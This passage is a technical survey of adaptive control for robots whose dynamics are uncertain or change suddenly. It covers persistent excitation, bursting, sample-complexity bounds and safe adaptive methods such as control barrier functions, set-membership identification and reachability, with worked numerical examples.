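Suppose b = c = 1 and the controller holds y at a constant 1. Then ẏ is zero, u is 1, and the error is e = ĉ − b̂. Every pair with b̂ = ĉ fits the data perfectly, whether both are 1, 2 or −0.5, so steady data determine only the ratio b/c. Gradient descent lowers one estimate by exactly as much as it raises the other. If it starts from b̂ = 3 and ĉ = 1, both estimates end at 2, the average of the starting guesses, instead of the true value of 1.

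Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Put the signals that multiply the unknowns into a vector φ = (u, −y). The motion is persistently exciting if some fixed window length T and some α > 0 satisfy

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T, for every starting time t.

This means that every stretch of length T must contain enough varied motion for each parameter, and each combination of parameters, to have its own visible effect. At the set-point, φ is always (1, −1), so the matrix on the left has eigenvalues 2T and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which b̂ and ĉ rise or fall together. Adding a sine wave to the command makes y lag behind u, so both eigenvalues become positive.

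### A burst, step by step

Anderson's review of adaptive-control failures uses this plant to explain bursting, in which a system behaves well for a long time, suddenly makes a large excursion and then recovers. The designer wants deviations from the set-point to die out at a rate of 5 per second, which means placing the pole at −5. With a feedback gain k, the true pole lies at −(c + bk). The controller has only the estimates ĉ and b̂, so it sets k = (5 − ĉ)/b̂. Steady data require only that ĉ equal b̂, so k = 5/b̂ − 1 and the true pole lies at −5/b̂.

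| Estimate b̂ | Gain k | True pole | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −5 | As designed |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | Half as fast as designed |
| 0.1 | 49 | −50 | Stable only if the loop delay is below about 0.032 s |
| −0.5 | −11 | +10 | Deviations grow tenfold every 0.23 s |

All four estimates fit the set-point data equally well. Small disturbances shift b̂ and ĉ up or down together, and the steady data can't correct the shift. Once both reach −0.5, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in 0.7 seconds.

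The excursion then produces the data needed to correct the controller's estimates. The deviation grows at 10 per second under a gain of −11, which implies 11b − c = 10. The set-point data had already implied b = c, so b = c = 1. As the adaptive law moves its estimates towards these values, the feedback becomes stabilising and the output settles. The data are then uninformative again, and the drift can resume. This temporary instability is a serious problem for a safety constraint, because the controller gets the data it needed to prevent the violation only from the violation itself.

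A designer who knows that b is positive can use projection to keep b̂ above, say, 0.5. The gain then never exceeds 9, and no estimate with b̂ = ĉ gives an unstable pole. But this fix depends on knowing the sign of b, which changes when a joint on the new body turns the other way.

Bursts can occur without a slow drift. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* analyses a plant y(t+1) = θ₀y(t) + a + u(t) whose controller does not account for the constant push a. The loop can rest exactly at a set-point y₀ with the wrong parameter estimate, θ̂ = θ₀ + a/y₀. For one set of values, with a = 0.9 and y₀ = 1, this resting point is stable. Linearising the same equations shows that lowering the set-point to 0.9 makes it unstable. The output then bursts repeatedly, because the ordinary dynamics pull it back from far away but it cannot settle at the resting point. This loop fails when the command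 is made smaller, unlike the MIT rule, which failed at a larger command.

Noise alone can have a similar effect, because the adaptive law feeds sensor noise into the controller's coefficients. In the simplest model Åström gives, the state decays on average but its distribution has fat tails. If the noise in the coefficient has intensity 1 and is unrelated to the other disturbances, the chance of exceeding a distant limit falls only as the inverse cube of that limit. Doubling the safety margin would then reduce violations by a factor of eight, far less than under a normal distribution. Above an intensity of 2 the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation measured in a short test means little.

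### How large a burst can get

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved a lower bound on the worst-case error of a wide class of estimators. Let the measured output be y = φᵀθ* + d, where θ* holds the true parameters and the disturbance d never exceeds δ. Suppose the estimator knows in advance only that θ* lies in some set M. If nothing guarantees that the motion stays informative, the signals and disturbance can be such that the prediction error keeps returning to

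(size of φ) × (largest distance from θ* to a point of M) + δ.

The proof constructs the burst in two phases. In the first, the signals are so weak that the disturbance can make one body look like another. If the true parameter is 1 and the signal is 0.003, an estimate of 4 changes the prediction by only 0.009, which is within a disturbance bound of 0.01, and the estimator settles on 4. In the second phase the signal rises to 1 and the prediction is wrong by 3. If the disturbance bound is cut to 0.001, the first phase needs a weaker signal, and the error in the second is still 3. Better sensors therefore don't improve the worst case, but a smaller set M does. A controller meant for many different bodies has a large M by design.

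Tsakalis then simulated a controller through alternating phases of this kind: 85 time units with a weak command and a misleading disturbance, followed by 15 with a strong command and no disturbance. A standard adaptive law with projection produced a burst at the start of every strong phase. Adding a dead zone reduced the bursts considerably but left a peak error close to 2 in those phases. A set-membership estimator, which keeps only the parameter values consistent with the data and the known disturbance bound, left an error of about 0.2. Running the standard law inside a set of parameter values that shrinks as data arrive worked best, and its error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent.

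Even the best of these remedies left an initial transient like that of the unrepaired law, because no data had yet shrunk the set of possible parameters. When the simulation began with the strong phase instead, the errors were smaller but more persistent, and the set stayed much larger because the estimator learned less without a large burst.

The remedies also assume a body that does not change. Tsakalis proved a similar lower bound for parameters that vary arbitrarily slowly. When there is little motion, the true parameters can change in a direction that has no effect on the measurements, and the error appears only when the motion increases. For example, a joint's damping could increase while the robot stands idle.

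### Data from one controller, predictions about another

A robot can move vigorously and still collect ambiguous data if its commands always depend on its state in the same way. Suppose the body follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) and the controller applies u(t) = −kx(t). Each step then multiplies the state by a − bk, and if k is fixed, the data determine only a − bk, not a and b separately.

| Body | Factor at k = 0.5 | Factor at k = 1 | Factor at k = 0.4 |
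|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| a = 0.2, b = −1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

At a gain of 0.5, no amount of data can distinguish these three bodies. If the controller assumes the first body and doubles its gain to settle faster, it will destabilise the third. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the general version of this ambiguity, with matrices A and B in place of a and b. Under the feedback u = Kx, the body (A, B) behaves exactly like the body (A − ΔK, B + Δ) for any matrix Δ.

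The ambiguity comes from a fixed feedback rule with no other signal entering the loop, and a small change to the rule can remove it. Briefly changing the gain from 0.5 to 0.4 distinguishes the three bodies in the table, and all of them stay stable. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström show in *Identification of processes in closed loop* that standard prediction-error methods give correct estimates in a number of cases with feedback. They add that feedback does not necessarily reduce accuracy and that the best test signals may even require it. If a body falls over without control, feedback is also necessary to collect any data.

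*Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, by Anderson and Gevers, proposes limiting each change of controller according to the Vinnicombe metric, a measure of how differently two systems behave under feedback. It also points out that when the plant is unknown, nobody can tell in advance whether the control objective is practical, and limiting the changes does not solve this. For example, a walking speed that suited the old body may need more torque than the new one has. *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, by Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, warns that a scheme that uses recorded data to rule out bad controllers can still, in some circumstances, switch on a destabilising one.

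### What a motionless robot reveals

A single robot joint shows how much a still body leaves open. Let q be the angle of a limb from the vertical:

I q̈ + d q̇ + m g l sin q = s u(t − τ)

Here I is the moment of inertia, d the damping, m the mass, l its distance from the joint, s the motor strength and τ the delay. At rest, the first two terms are zero and the delay has no effect, so the equation reduces to m g l sin q = su.

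| Property | What standing still reveals | What would reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Only ml/s, blurred by static friction | A force sensor, or comparison with a known weight |
| Inertia | Nothing | Speeding up and braking |
| Motor strength | Only its ratio to the load | Pushing against a force sensor |
| Delay | Nothing | A sudden change of command |
| Direction of the joint axis | The sign of the holding torque, if gravity loads the joint | A small push in one direction |

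A horizontal arm holding 2 kilograms at 0.5 metres needs the same torque, 9.8 newton-metres, as one holding 1 kilogram at 1 metre. But the load's moment of inertia is 0.5 kg·m² for the first arm and 1 kg·m² for the second. If both arms turn at 2 radians per second and brake with a net 20 newton-metres, the first stops within 0.05 radians and the second within 0.10, so only the second would hit a joint stop 0.07 radians away.

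Rich motion removes most of these ambiguities, but not all. Doubling I, d, ml and s together leaves every motion of the joint unchanged, so joint angles and commands alone cannot determine their overall scale. This matters most for limits on contact force, because a motor twice as strong as the controller's estimate presses twice as hard. To determine the scale, the controller needs a known reference, such as a calibrated force sensor or a link of known mass.

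A reversed joint axis is easy to detect but leaves very little time to respond. If the motor turns the wrong way, the feedback pushes the limb away from its target. Ignoring damping, with the position gain of 20 newton-metres per radian from the quadruped controller described earlier and a limb with a moment of inertia of 0.2 kg·m², errors grow exponentially at a rate of √(20/0.2) = 10 per second. An error of 0.01 radians therefore reaches 0.1 radians in 0.3 seconds. At that point, the 0.4-second history the quadruped uses would still contain some data from before the change.

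### How quickly the error falls

Older theorems on identification mostly describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. Since about 2011, researchers have worked out what a finite record can guarantee. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, illustrate the difference with x(t+1) = ax(t) + noise, where |a| < 1. For a long record of T samples, the least-squares estimate of a has a typical error of

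√((1 − a²)/T).

With a = 0.9, the formula gives an error of about 0.1 after 20 samples and 0.01 after 2,000. At 50 samples a second, that extra decimal place of accuracy requires 40 seconds of data instead of 0.4. The formula is only a rough guide for a record as short as 20 samples, which is why the finite-sample theorems also include a burn-in time, the minimum record length for their guarantees to apply.

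Estimating a model with many states to an accuracy of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² and to the number of states plus commands. Fewer samples are needed when the motion is larger relative to the noise in the direction that is hardest to excite. A linear model of a four-legged robot with 12 joints has 36 states (positions and speeds of the joints and trunk) and 12 commands. If every coefficient is unknown, least squares needs at least 48 samples, or nearly a second of motion. A real robot usually has far fewer unknowns, because mechanics fixes most of the coefficients.

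Tsiamis and colleagues caution that the constants in these guarantees are typically large, so the guarantees are better at describing how difficulty scales than at predicting a particular waiting time. The basic results also assume a linear, unchanging system with independent random noise and no hidden states. They further assume that the system's state does not grow exponentially by itself, which is violated when a robot tips over.

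### Bodies that cost exponentially much to learn

If commands or noise move every state directly, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, prove this and then show how badly things can go otherwise. Their hard case is a chain in which a signal enters at one end and each state passes on less than half of it to the next. By the far end, almost nothing is left to measure. For a class of systems that includes such chains, any identification method needs at least

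N ≥ (4ⁿ⁻³ / 3ε²) · log(1/δ)

samples in the worst case, where n is the number of states, ε a suitable accuracy and δ the accepted chance of failure. Every additional state quadruples the bound. The alternative is to keep the number of samples modest and let the energy of the commands grow exponentially with n.

A controller does not always need a complete model, so Tsiamis and colleagues asked whether stabilising an unknown system can be just as expensive. It can, and their example has much in common with a reversed joint. Two systems are identical except for the sign of one coupling, through which every command must act on a state that does not settle by itself. A gain that stabilises one system fails on the other. To learn the sign, the controller has to send a signal down a chain that weakens it by a factor μ < 1 at each link. The theorem says

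Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² log(1/3δ),

where σ² is the average squared size of the command and κ, the controllability index, is roughly the number of steps a command needs to reach the farthest state. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum works out as follows.

| Controllability index κ | Samples needed, at least | Time at 50 samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 s |
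| 4 | 61 | 1.2 s |
| 10 | about 249,000 | 83 minutes |

An ordinary joint with its own motor has an index of 2, and one with a springy transmission has 4, so most robot joints are near the easy end. The bound holds only for the worst systems in the class, and the construction needs noise that acts on just some of the states. The paper left open whether equally hard examples exist when noise acts on every state. The left-hand side of the bound multiplies time by the square of the command, so commands ten times larger can cut the minimum time by a factor of a hundred, and commands ten times smaller lengthen it by the same factor.

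Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, show another way that controlling an unknown system can be exponentially hard. Their system has no noise and a separate command for every state, which would make it easy by the standards of Tsiamis and Pappas. But it is unstable, and the controller starts without any feedback rule known to stabilise it. The matrix that governs the system is random, and a controller that knew it could cancel the motion at once. Each observation shows only how the matrix acts in directions the controller has already tried, while part of the next state points in a new direction. Chen and Hazan prove that, when the number of states d is large, the squared size of the state very probably at least doubles at each of the first d/8 steps. With 160 states, the state grows to about 700 times its original size in 20 steps.

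No robot resembles a random matrix in which every state strongly drives every other. The assumption that no stabilizing controller is available is closer to practice. If the old policy still keeps the new body upright, even clumsily, Chen and Hazan's lower bound does not apply, and known methods can improve on that policy. For some systems, though, Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the difficulty of improving it still grows exponentially with the number of states. If the old policy makes the robot fall, the theorem shows that no general-purpose learning method can guarantee recovery. Chen and Hazan's own algorithm identifies the system by injecting a series of commands, each large enough to outweigh the effects of the earlier ones, which would be unsafe for a robot near people.

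Later work narrows the problem to the unstable part of the system. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022) gives an algorithm that needs roughly k samples, where k is the number of unstable modes. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, extend this to noisy systems and prove that the controller stabilises the system before the state exceeds 2^O(k log n), where n is the number of states. A standing robot might have two unstable modes, toppling forwards and toppling sideways. With 36 states and a constant of one in the exponent, the bound is 36², or about 1,300. By comparison, the pendulum in the previous section could not recover once its lean had grown by a factor of four.

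*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) finds that its method, which concentrates on unstable modes, needs more data as the slowest of the stable modes approaches instability. The method also learns from many separate trajectories, which suits a simulator better than a robot that has one chance to stay upright.

### Moving enough to learn and little enough to stay safe

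A command to an unfamiliar body has two jobs. It steers the robot, and the response to it provides information about the body. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control around 1960. A one-step example shows why a controller that thinks only about steering can get stuck. Let the next state be x + bu, and let the controller's belief about b have mean b̂ and variance p. The command that minimises the expected square of the next state is

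u = −b̂x / (b̂² + p).

With x = 1 and b̂ = 0.5, the controller's command is −2 if its estimate of b has zero variance and −0.4 if the variance is 1. If b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, as when a joint axis may be reversed, b̂ is zero and so is the command. A zero command gives the controller no information about b, so the next command is also zero.

A dual controller would control the body slightly worse now in order to learn the sign. In principle, it can compute the best compromise by accounting for every possible future measurement and how each would change its estimates. This calculation is unmanageable for all but the smallest problems, so engineers commonly approximate it by adding a small probing signal to the normal command.

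A smaller probe takes longer to give an accurate estimate. If a probe should change a joint's speed by A and each measurement has independent noise of size σ, the relative error in the estimated response after N samples is about σ/(A√N). With noise of 0.05 radians per second and a probe of 0.1 radians per second, a single sample gives the right direction of motion about 98% of the time, so one sample is usually enough to detect a reversed axis. Estimating the motor's strength to within 10% takes 25 samples, or half a second at 50 samples per second. Halving the probe raises this to two seconds.

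The safety constraint sets the largest probe the robot can use, and the time available sets the smallest one that is informative enough. If the robot has 0.28 seconds before a fall becomes unavoidable, as in the pendulum example, it can collect 14 samples. A 10% estimate then requires a probe of at least 0.13 radians per second. If the joint is within 0.1 radians per second of its speed limit, no probe in that direction is both safe and informative enough. The robot then has to accept a coarser estimate, which more margin before the change could have prevented.

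A small probe can also cause a large response. Tsiamis and colleagues examine chains of integrators, in which each state accumulates the one before it. Small exploratory signals build up along such a chain, and the performance lost while learning can grow exponentially with the chain's length. They therefore find problems both when states are too hard to excite and when they are too easy to excite.

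The remaining option is to stop adapting when the data are uninformative, as Åström recommended in reply to the Rohrs counterexample. Software can track the smallest eigenvalue of the recent data matrix and, when it falls too low, freeze either all the estimates or only the combinations of parameters that the data don't determine. This prevents the drift behind Anderson's burst. But the controller then relies on an old description of the body until the data become informative again, so if a motor weakens while the robot stands still, the controller won't detect the change until the robot next needs its full strength.

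## Which methods keep constraints while the body is still uncertain

A controller can keep a constraint without knowing exactly which body it is driving, as long as each command is safe for every body it might be driving. The methods in this section differ in how they describe the possible bodies, how they rule some out, and what the robot does when no command is safe for every possible body.

### Safe sets

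A robot 5 centimetres from a wall and moving fast towards it has not yet broken the constraint "do not touch the wall", but it can no longer avoid breaking it. A safe set contains only states from which some available sequence of commands keeps the constraint from then on, so it excludes states like this one.

In the earlier stopping-distance formula, a = F/m is the rate at which the brakes can slow the robot, and the safe set is D ≥ v²/(2a). When a falls, the safe set shrinks, even though the obstacle and the constraint have not changed.

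| Braking | Distance needed from 1 m/s | Highest safe speed 0.2 m from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| At once, at 4 m/s² | 0.125 m | 1.26 m/s |
| At once, at 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | 0.89 m/s |
| At 2 m/s², after 0.4 s spent identifying the body | 0.65 m | 0.40 m/s |

Braking late does more harm here than the weak brakes do. If the brakes can slow the robot at only 2 m/s², braking as hard as possible from the start would stop it in 0.25 metres. The robot would need no estimate of its brakes to do this, and could measure their strength as it slowed. But a controller that assumes 4 m/s² would not brake until the obstacle was 0.125 metres away, and the robot would hit it at 0.71 m/s.

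### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safe set into a test for each command. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard condition on ḣ, the rate at which the safety margin h changes:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero, and the simplest choice is a constant times h. The condition then lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all at the edge of the set. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, at every state in the set, some available command meets this condition. A safety filter then selects the command that meets it and is closest to the policy's output.

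In the braking example h = D − v²/(2a), and a deceleration of b gives ḣ = −v(1 − b/a). With α(h) = 5h, the filter requires

b ≥ a(1 − 5h/v).

At 1 m/s with a = 4, the filter requires no braking while h is above 0.2 metres, 2 m/s² when h is 0.1 metres, and the full 4 m/s² when h reaches zero. If the brakes deliver only half of what the filter commands, the margin is still falling at 0.5 m/s when h reaches zero, so the robot leaves the set despite the command for full braking.

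### Adaptive barrier functions

Taylor and Ames allow for unknown parameters θ in the robot's own dynamics, though they assume that the effect of each command is known. A robot that drifts towards a wall, perhaps because its wheels slip on a slope, makes a simple case:

ẋ = u − θ

The distance to the wall is x, the commanded speed away from it is u, and the unknown drift θ lies between 0 and 0.4 m/s. The safety margin is h = x. Taylor and Ames subtract a penalty for the estimation error and make sure that the result never falls:

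h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ) ≥ 0

Because the penalty is never negative, h stays at or above zero even if the estimate θ̂ never approaches the true θ. For the inequality to hold at the start, the adaptation rate γ must be at least c²/(2h₀), where c is an upper bound on the initial estimate's error and h₀ is the starting margin. With c = 0.4 m/s, a robot that starts 8 centimetres from the wall needs γ ≥ 1, and one that starts 0.8 centimetres away needs γ ≥ 10.

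For this robot the adaptive law reduces to dθ̂/dt = γ. The estimate rises at a constant rate however the robot has drifted, so the controller becomes more conservative without identifying the body. Taylor and Ames limit this by adapting only near the edge of the safe set. In their cruise-control simulation, the initial friction estimates were ten times too high, so the controller overestimated how quickly the car would slow down, but the filter still kept a safe gap to the car ahead.

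The filter must choose commands for which the predicted margin never falls (ḣ ≥ 0), so the robot may not approach the edge even slowly. This is stricter than the ordinary condition, which allows a slow approach. Taylor and Ames show that the ordinary condition can fail here. In a system that must keep x between −1 and 1, it lets the state and the estimate settle into a repeating cycle that carries x past both limits.

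Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, restore the freedom to approach the edge by moving the edge inwards. Their filter keeps

h ≥ (error bound)²/(2γ).

| Bound on the error in the drift | Margin with γ = 1 | Margin with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 8 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 0.8 m/s | 32 cm | 3.2 cm |

In the drift example, if the true drift is 0.4 m/s and the estimate starts at zero, the estimate takes 0.4/γ seconds to reach the true value. The average error over that time is 0.2 m/s, so the robot drifts 0.08/γ metres, which is exactly the margin the formula gives. A filter that assumed a drift of 0.4 m/s from the start would need no margin here, but the robot would start less gently.

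Command delay can outweigh the benefit of a very high γ in the formula. If commands take effect 0.1 seconds late, the robot drifts another 4 centimetres before the first correction arrives, which is five times the margin for γ = 10. Lopez and colleagues warn that fast adaptation has well-known side effects and recommend reducing the error bound instead of raising γ.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) uses one adaptive law both to reduce prediction error and to respond to danger. The response to danger is weighted by 1/(h(1 + h)), which is 0.5 when h is 1 and 99 when h is 0.01, so the estimate changes fastest near the edge of the safe set. Kamaldar proves that the state stays in the safe set even without persistent excitation. The proof assumes that the parameters are constant and that the effect of each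 command is known. A delay would do the most harm near the edge, where adaptation speeds up very steeply.

### Keeping every body that fits the data

Set-membership identification keeps only the parameter values that fit the data, and a safety filter can then use the worst of the remaining values. Tsakalis tested this method as a remedy for bursts.

Suppose a robot's brakes could slow it at anywhere from 1 to 5 m/s². At the weakest braking, it needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 m/s, so that is the safe stopping distance. In a brief test of full braking, the robot measures 2.2 m/s², with an error of at most 0.5, so its true braking is between 1.7 and 2.7 m/s². The safe distance falls to 0.29 metres.

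Lopez and colleagues add this step to their filter and test it on a simulated aircraft that must not pitch faster than 50 degrees per second. The ranges for two unknown aerodynamic coefficients shrank by 63% and 90.5%, and the aircraft could use 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. A gentler manoeuvre revealed less about one of the coefficients, and that coefficient's range shrank by only 16.5%. The aircraft stayed within the limit on both manoeuvres, so the less informative data made the filter more conservative but not unsafe.

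This guarantee fails if the body changes. If the brakes in the example weaken to 1.2 m/s², the next measurement might be 1.3. That measurement is consistent with values from 0.8 to 1.8, but the old data allow only 1.7 to 2.7. Software that keeps only the overlap would estimate braking at 1.7 to 1.8 m/s², a narrower range than before that excludes the true value. The predicted stopping distance would be 0.29 metres, but the robot would need 0.42. A measurement of 1.0 would have left no overlap, which would at least have exposed the change.

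A designer can let the set of possible parameters grow between measurements at the fastest rate the parameters could change. This works for gradual changes, such as a motor warming up or a gearbox wearing. But when a joint locks, its parameters can move across the whole range in one step, so the set would have to return to its original size before each measurement.

### Planning with the whole set

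Model-predictive control plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first, and plans again with the new measurements. Tube predictive control surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains the path of every body the robot might have, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. Adaptive predictive control narrows the tube as set-membership identification rules out bodies.

In the braking example, a robot braking fully from 1 m/s could be anywhere within an 8-centimetre range after 0.2 seconds if its deceleration is between 1 and 5 m/s². The test measurement narrows that range to 2 centimetres. Feedback within the plan can narrow the tube further, because the controller can correct deviations as they appear.

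A plan that stays safe for one second may end in a state from which a collision is unavoidable. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, note that predictive control therefore needs extra conditions, such as a final set of states in which the robot can remain, to guarantee that a safe plan will always exist. For a wheeled robot or an arm with brakes, standing still can serve as that final set. A legged robot in mid-stride needs a balanced final state, and whether it can reach one depends on the masses and motors it is still identifying. Computation is another obstacle because the planner has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update.

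### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The braking formula gives the largest possible safe set for a very simple robot. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a general way to compute such a set. It assigns every state s a value

V(s) = the greatest, over all policies, of the smallest h the robot will ever reach from s.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, write this as an equation that a computer can solve by repeated updates:

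V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(next state) }

If V(s) is 0.05, the robot can keep a margin of at least 0.05 if it acts optimally. If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually breaks the constraint. For example, h could be the distance to an obstacle, with the robot 0.2 metres away and moving towards it at 1 m/s. If the robot can brake at 4 m/s², V is 0.075 metres. If it can brake at only 2 m/s², V is −0.05 metres, so a collision is already certain when the measured distance is 0.2 metres.

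When the body is uncertain, the calculation can take the worst case over the full range of parameter values at every step. The result then holds even if the body changes mid-run, as long as its parameters stay within that range. Set-membership identification loses this protection when it permanently discards parameter values.

Computing V exactly is practical only for small systems. With 20 points per state variable, a grid needs 64 million points for six variables and about 7 × 10⁴⁶ for the 36 variables of a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, as Tabbara and colleagues do for several robot arms, but the approximation lacks the guarantee of the exact V.

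### Unknown motor strength

The adaptive filters of Taylor and Ames, Lopez and colleagues, and Kamaldar all assume that the effect of a command is known. A new body often violates this assumption, since its motors may be weaker or its limbs heavier. The error in the predicted effect then grows with the size of the command, so the results of a filter's stronger interventions are less certain.

*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) presents a filter that keeps constraints during adaptation, for systems that are linear apart from uncertainty of a known form. Each actuator has an unknown strength λ between two known positive limits. Far from the edge of the safe set, the filter acts as though adaptation had already succeeded. Close to the edge it assumes the worst strength and parameters in the range, and in between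 it blends the two. The zone where the worst case affects the filter narrows as the tracking error falls, so early uncertainty does not restrict the robot permanently. The proof does not require the robot to move in ways that reveal its unknown parameters.

The theorem places no upper limit on the command. If a motor might deliver only a fifth of its nominal torque, the filter can compensate by commanding five times as much, but a real motor that is already at its limit cannot produce more torque.

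Daş and colleagues include command limits. Their filter relies on a backup controller, a simple manoeuvre that the designer has shown to be safe for every body in the allowed range. Before each command, the filter predicts where the backup manoeuvre would take the robot. It allows the command only if the predicted path stays safe with enough margin to cover the remaining error in each parameter.

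The adaptive filter was tested on a simulated drone about 59% heavier than the mass in its model. The drone had to stay above a minimum height and away from a wall. A backup filter that used the wrong mass intervened too late, and the drone dropped below the height limit. The adaptive filter kept every constraint, with thrust within limits. Its backup manoeuvre was full thrust with a slight tilt, which can work only if full thrust can lift the heaviest body in the range.

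Longer predictions require much larger margins. Daş and colleagues' general bound multiplies a constant model error by (e^(LT) − 1)/L, where T is the prediction time and L measures how quickly nearby paths can separate. With L = 5 per second, close to the rate at which the 0.4-metre pendulum falls, the factor is 1.3 for a 0.4-second prediction and 29 for a one-second prediction. The margin is also largest at the start, when the controller has the least information.

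### Sudden changes

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes that happen without warning. As in multiple-model adaptive control, its software scores a set of ready-made models. The score is based on each model's prediction error over a short window of recent data. The filter can require a command to be safe under every model whose score is close to the best, rather than under the best model alone. Old data leave the window within 0.1 seconds, so a model that fitted badly before a change can be considered again soon after it.

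In the test, a simulated drone carried an unknown load through five gates while the wind reversed three times. Each filter started from the same 26 positions. Intervention in the table is the summed squared difference between the filter's commands and the original ones, averaged over 13 starts.

| Filter | No collision | No collision and reached the goal | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the true parameters | 100% | 100% | 47 |
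| Model bank, best model only | 100% | 100% | 43 |
| Robust adaptive barrier function | 88% | 88% | 395 |
| L1 adaptive estimate | 69% | 62% | 61 |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% | 73 |
| Fixed worst case | 100% | 0% | – |
| Fixed nominal model | 46% | 0% | – |

The comparison favours the model bank in some respects. The bank's models included the load's effect on motor strength, whereas the three adaptive competitors treated everything as an outside force. The worst-case filter lacked the tilt control that the adaptive filters used to steer sideways. It had a perfect safety record because it climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and did not return.

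The model bank's guarantee holds only if the bank always contains a model that does not overestimate the real body's safety, and the filter has not discarded that model. The change in the body must also not by itself break the intermediate safety conditions that the proof tracks, and there must be a command that satisfies the constraints under every retained model.

The second condition is hard to meet immediately after a change, when every measurement in the window still comes from the old body. To be certain of keeping a suitable model, the filter would have to keep every model the body could have changed into, which would make it a worst-case filter again. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a large enough tolerance exists, but the controller cannot compute the smallest sufficient one, so they chose theirs by experiment. Raising the tolerance increased the median closest approach to an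 obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

The perfect score in simulation is therefore evidence about moderate disturbances on a drone that usually had room to recover, but it does not establish survival at every moment after an arbitrary change. The number of models required is another limit. The simulation used 11,341 models for five unknowns, and a version on a real drone used 250,000 for two. Covering ten values for each of 12 unknown motor strengths would require a trillion models.

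### When no command is safe

As the range of possible bodies widens, fewer commands are safe for all of them. Kamaldar points out that the set of certified commands can become empty even though a safe command exists for the real body. Two possible bodies are enough to show this. Suppose a robot must not let x rise above 1, and it moves according to

ẋ = 0.5 + bu,

where b is either +1 or −1 because a joint axis may be reversed. At x = 1, the first body needs u ≤ −0.5 and the second needs u ≥ 0.5. No command satisfies both, however strong the motors are. Without the constant push of 0.5, the command u = 0 would be safe for both bodies, and the robot could wait. A robot arm that holds itself still with brakes is in this better position, while a robot that needs constant effort to stay upright is in the worse one.

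When a safety filter finds no acceptable command, what it does instead can determine whether the robot collides. In the drone simulation of AL-Sunni and colleagues, the filter passed on the original command, which steered the drone straight toward the goal. Every collision among the three competing adaptive methods happened after the filter did this. Daş and colleagues instead switch to a backup controller, which keeps the constraint as long as the robot is still in a state from which that controller works for the real body. Some filters relax the constraint as little as possible, but then they can't guarantee that the robot will keep it.

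Uncertainty about the body makes a robot more cautious even when a safe command exists. At 1 m/s, a robot that must allow for braking as weak as 1 m/s² keeps 0.5 metres from obstacles, four times the distance it would need with braking of 4 m/s². In a corridor, margins on both sides can leave no room to pass. A simpler version of Fisher and colleagues' method has this problem, and fails if part of the safe set is narrower than the largest tracking error the uncertainty could cause. They advise removing the narrow part from the safe set or relaxing the constraint.

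### What the designer must know first

Each guarantee replaces exact knowledge of the body with some weaker knowledge, which the designer must have before the robot moves.

| Method | Dynamics and parameters | Actuators | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | Exact model | Exact strength and limits | Inside the safe set |
| Taylor and Ames | Known equations, linear in the unknowns; bound on the first error | Exact strength | Inside by a margin that depends on γ |
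| Lopez and colleagues, with set-membership | The same, with a fixed range for each unknown and a bound on measurement error | Exact strength | Inside the tightened set |
| Tube or adaptive predictive control | Known equations; range of parameters and disturbances | Limits, and a range of strengths | One from which a safe plan exists |
| Reachability | Known equations; range of parameters | Limits, and a range of strengths | V ≥ 0 for the worst body |
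| Fisher and colleagues | Linear apart from a known form of uncertainty; range of parameters | Known sign, minimum and maximum strength | Inside the safe set |
| Daş and colleagues | Known equations, linear in constant unknowns; range for each | Limits, and a range of strengths | One from which the backup works, with margin |
| AL-Sunni and colleagues | A bank with a suitably pessimistic model | Covered by the bank | Inside the safe set |

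The table leaves out delay because the barrier-function proofs described here do not account for extra lag between a command and its effect. A designer who knows the delay can include commands sent but not yet in effect in the model of the robot's state.

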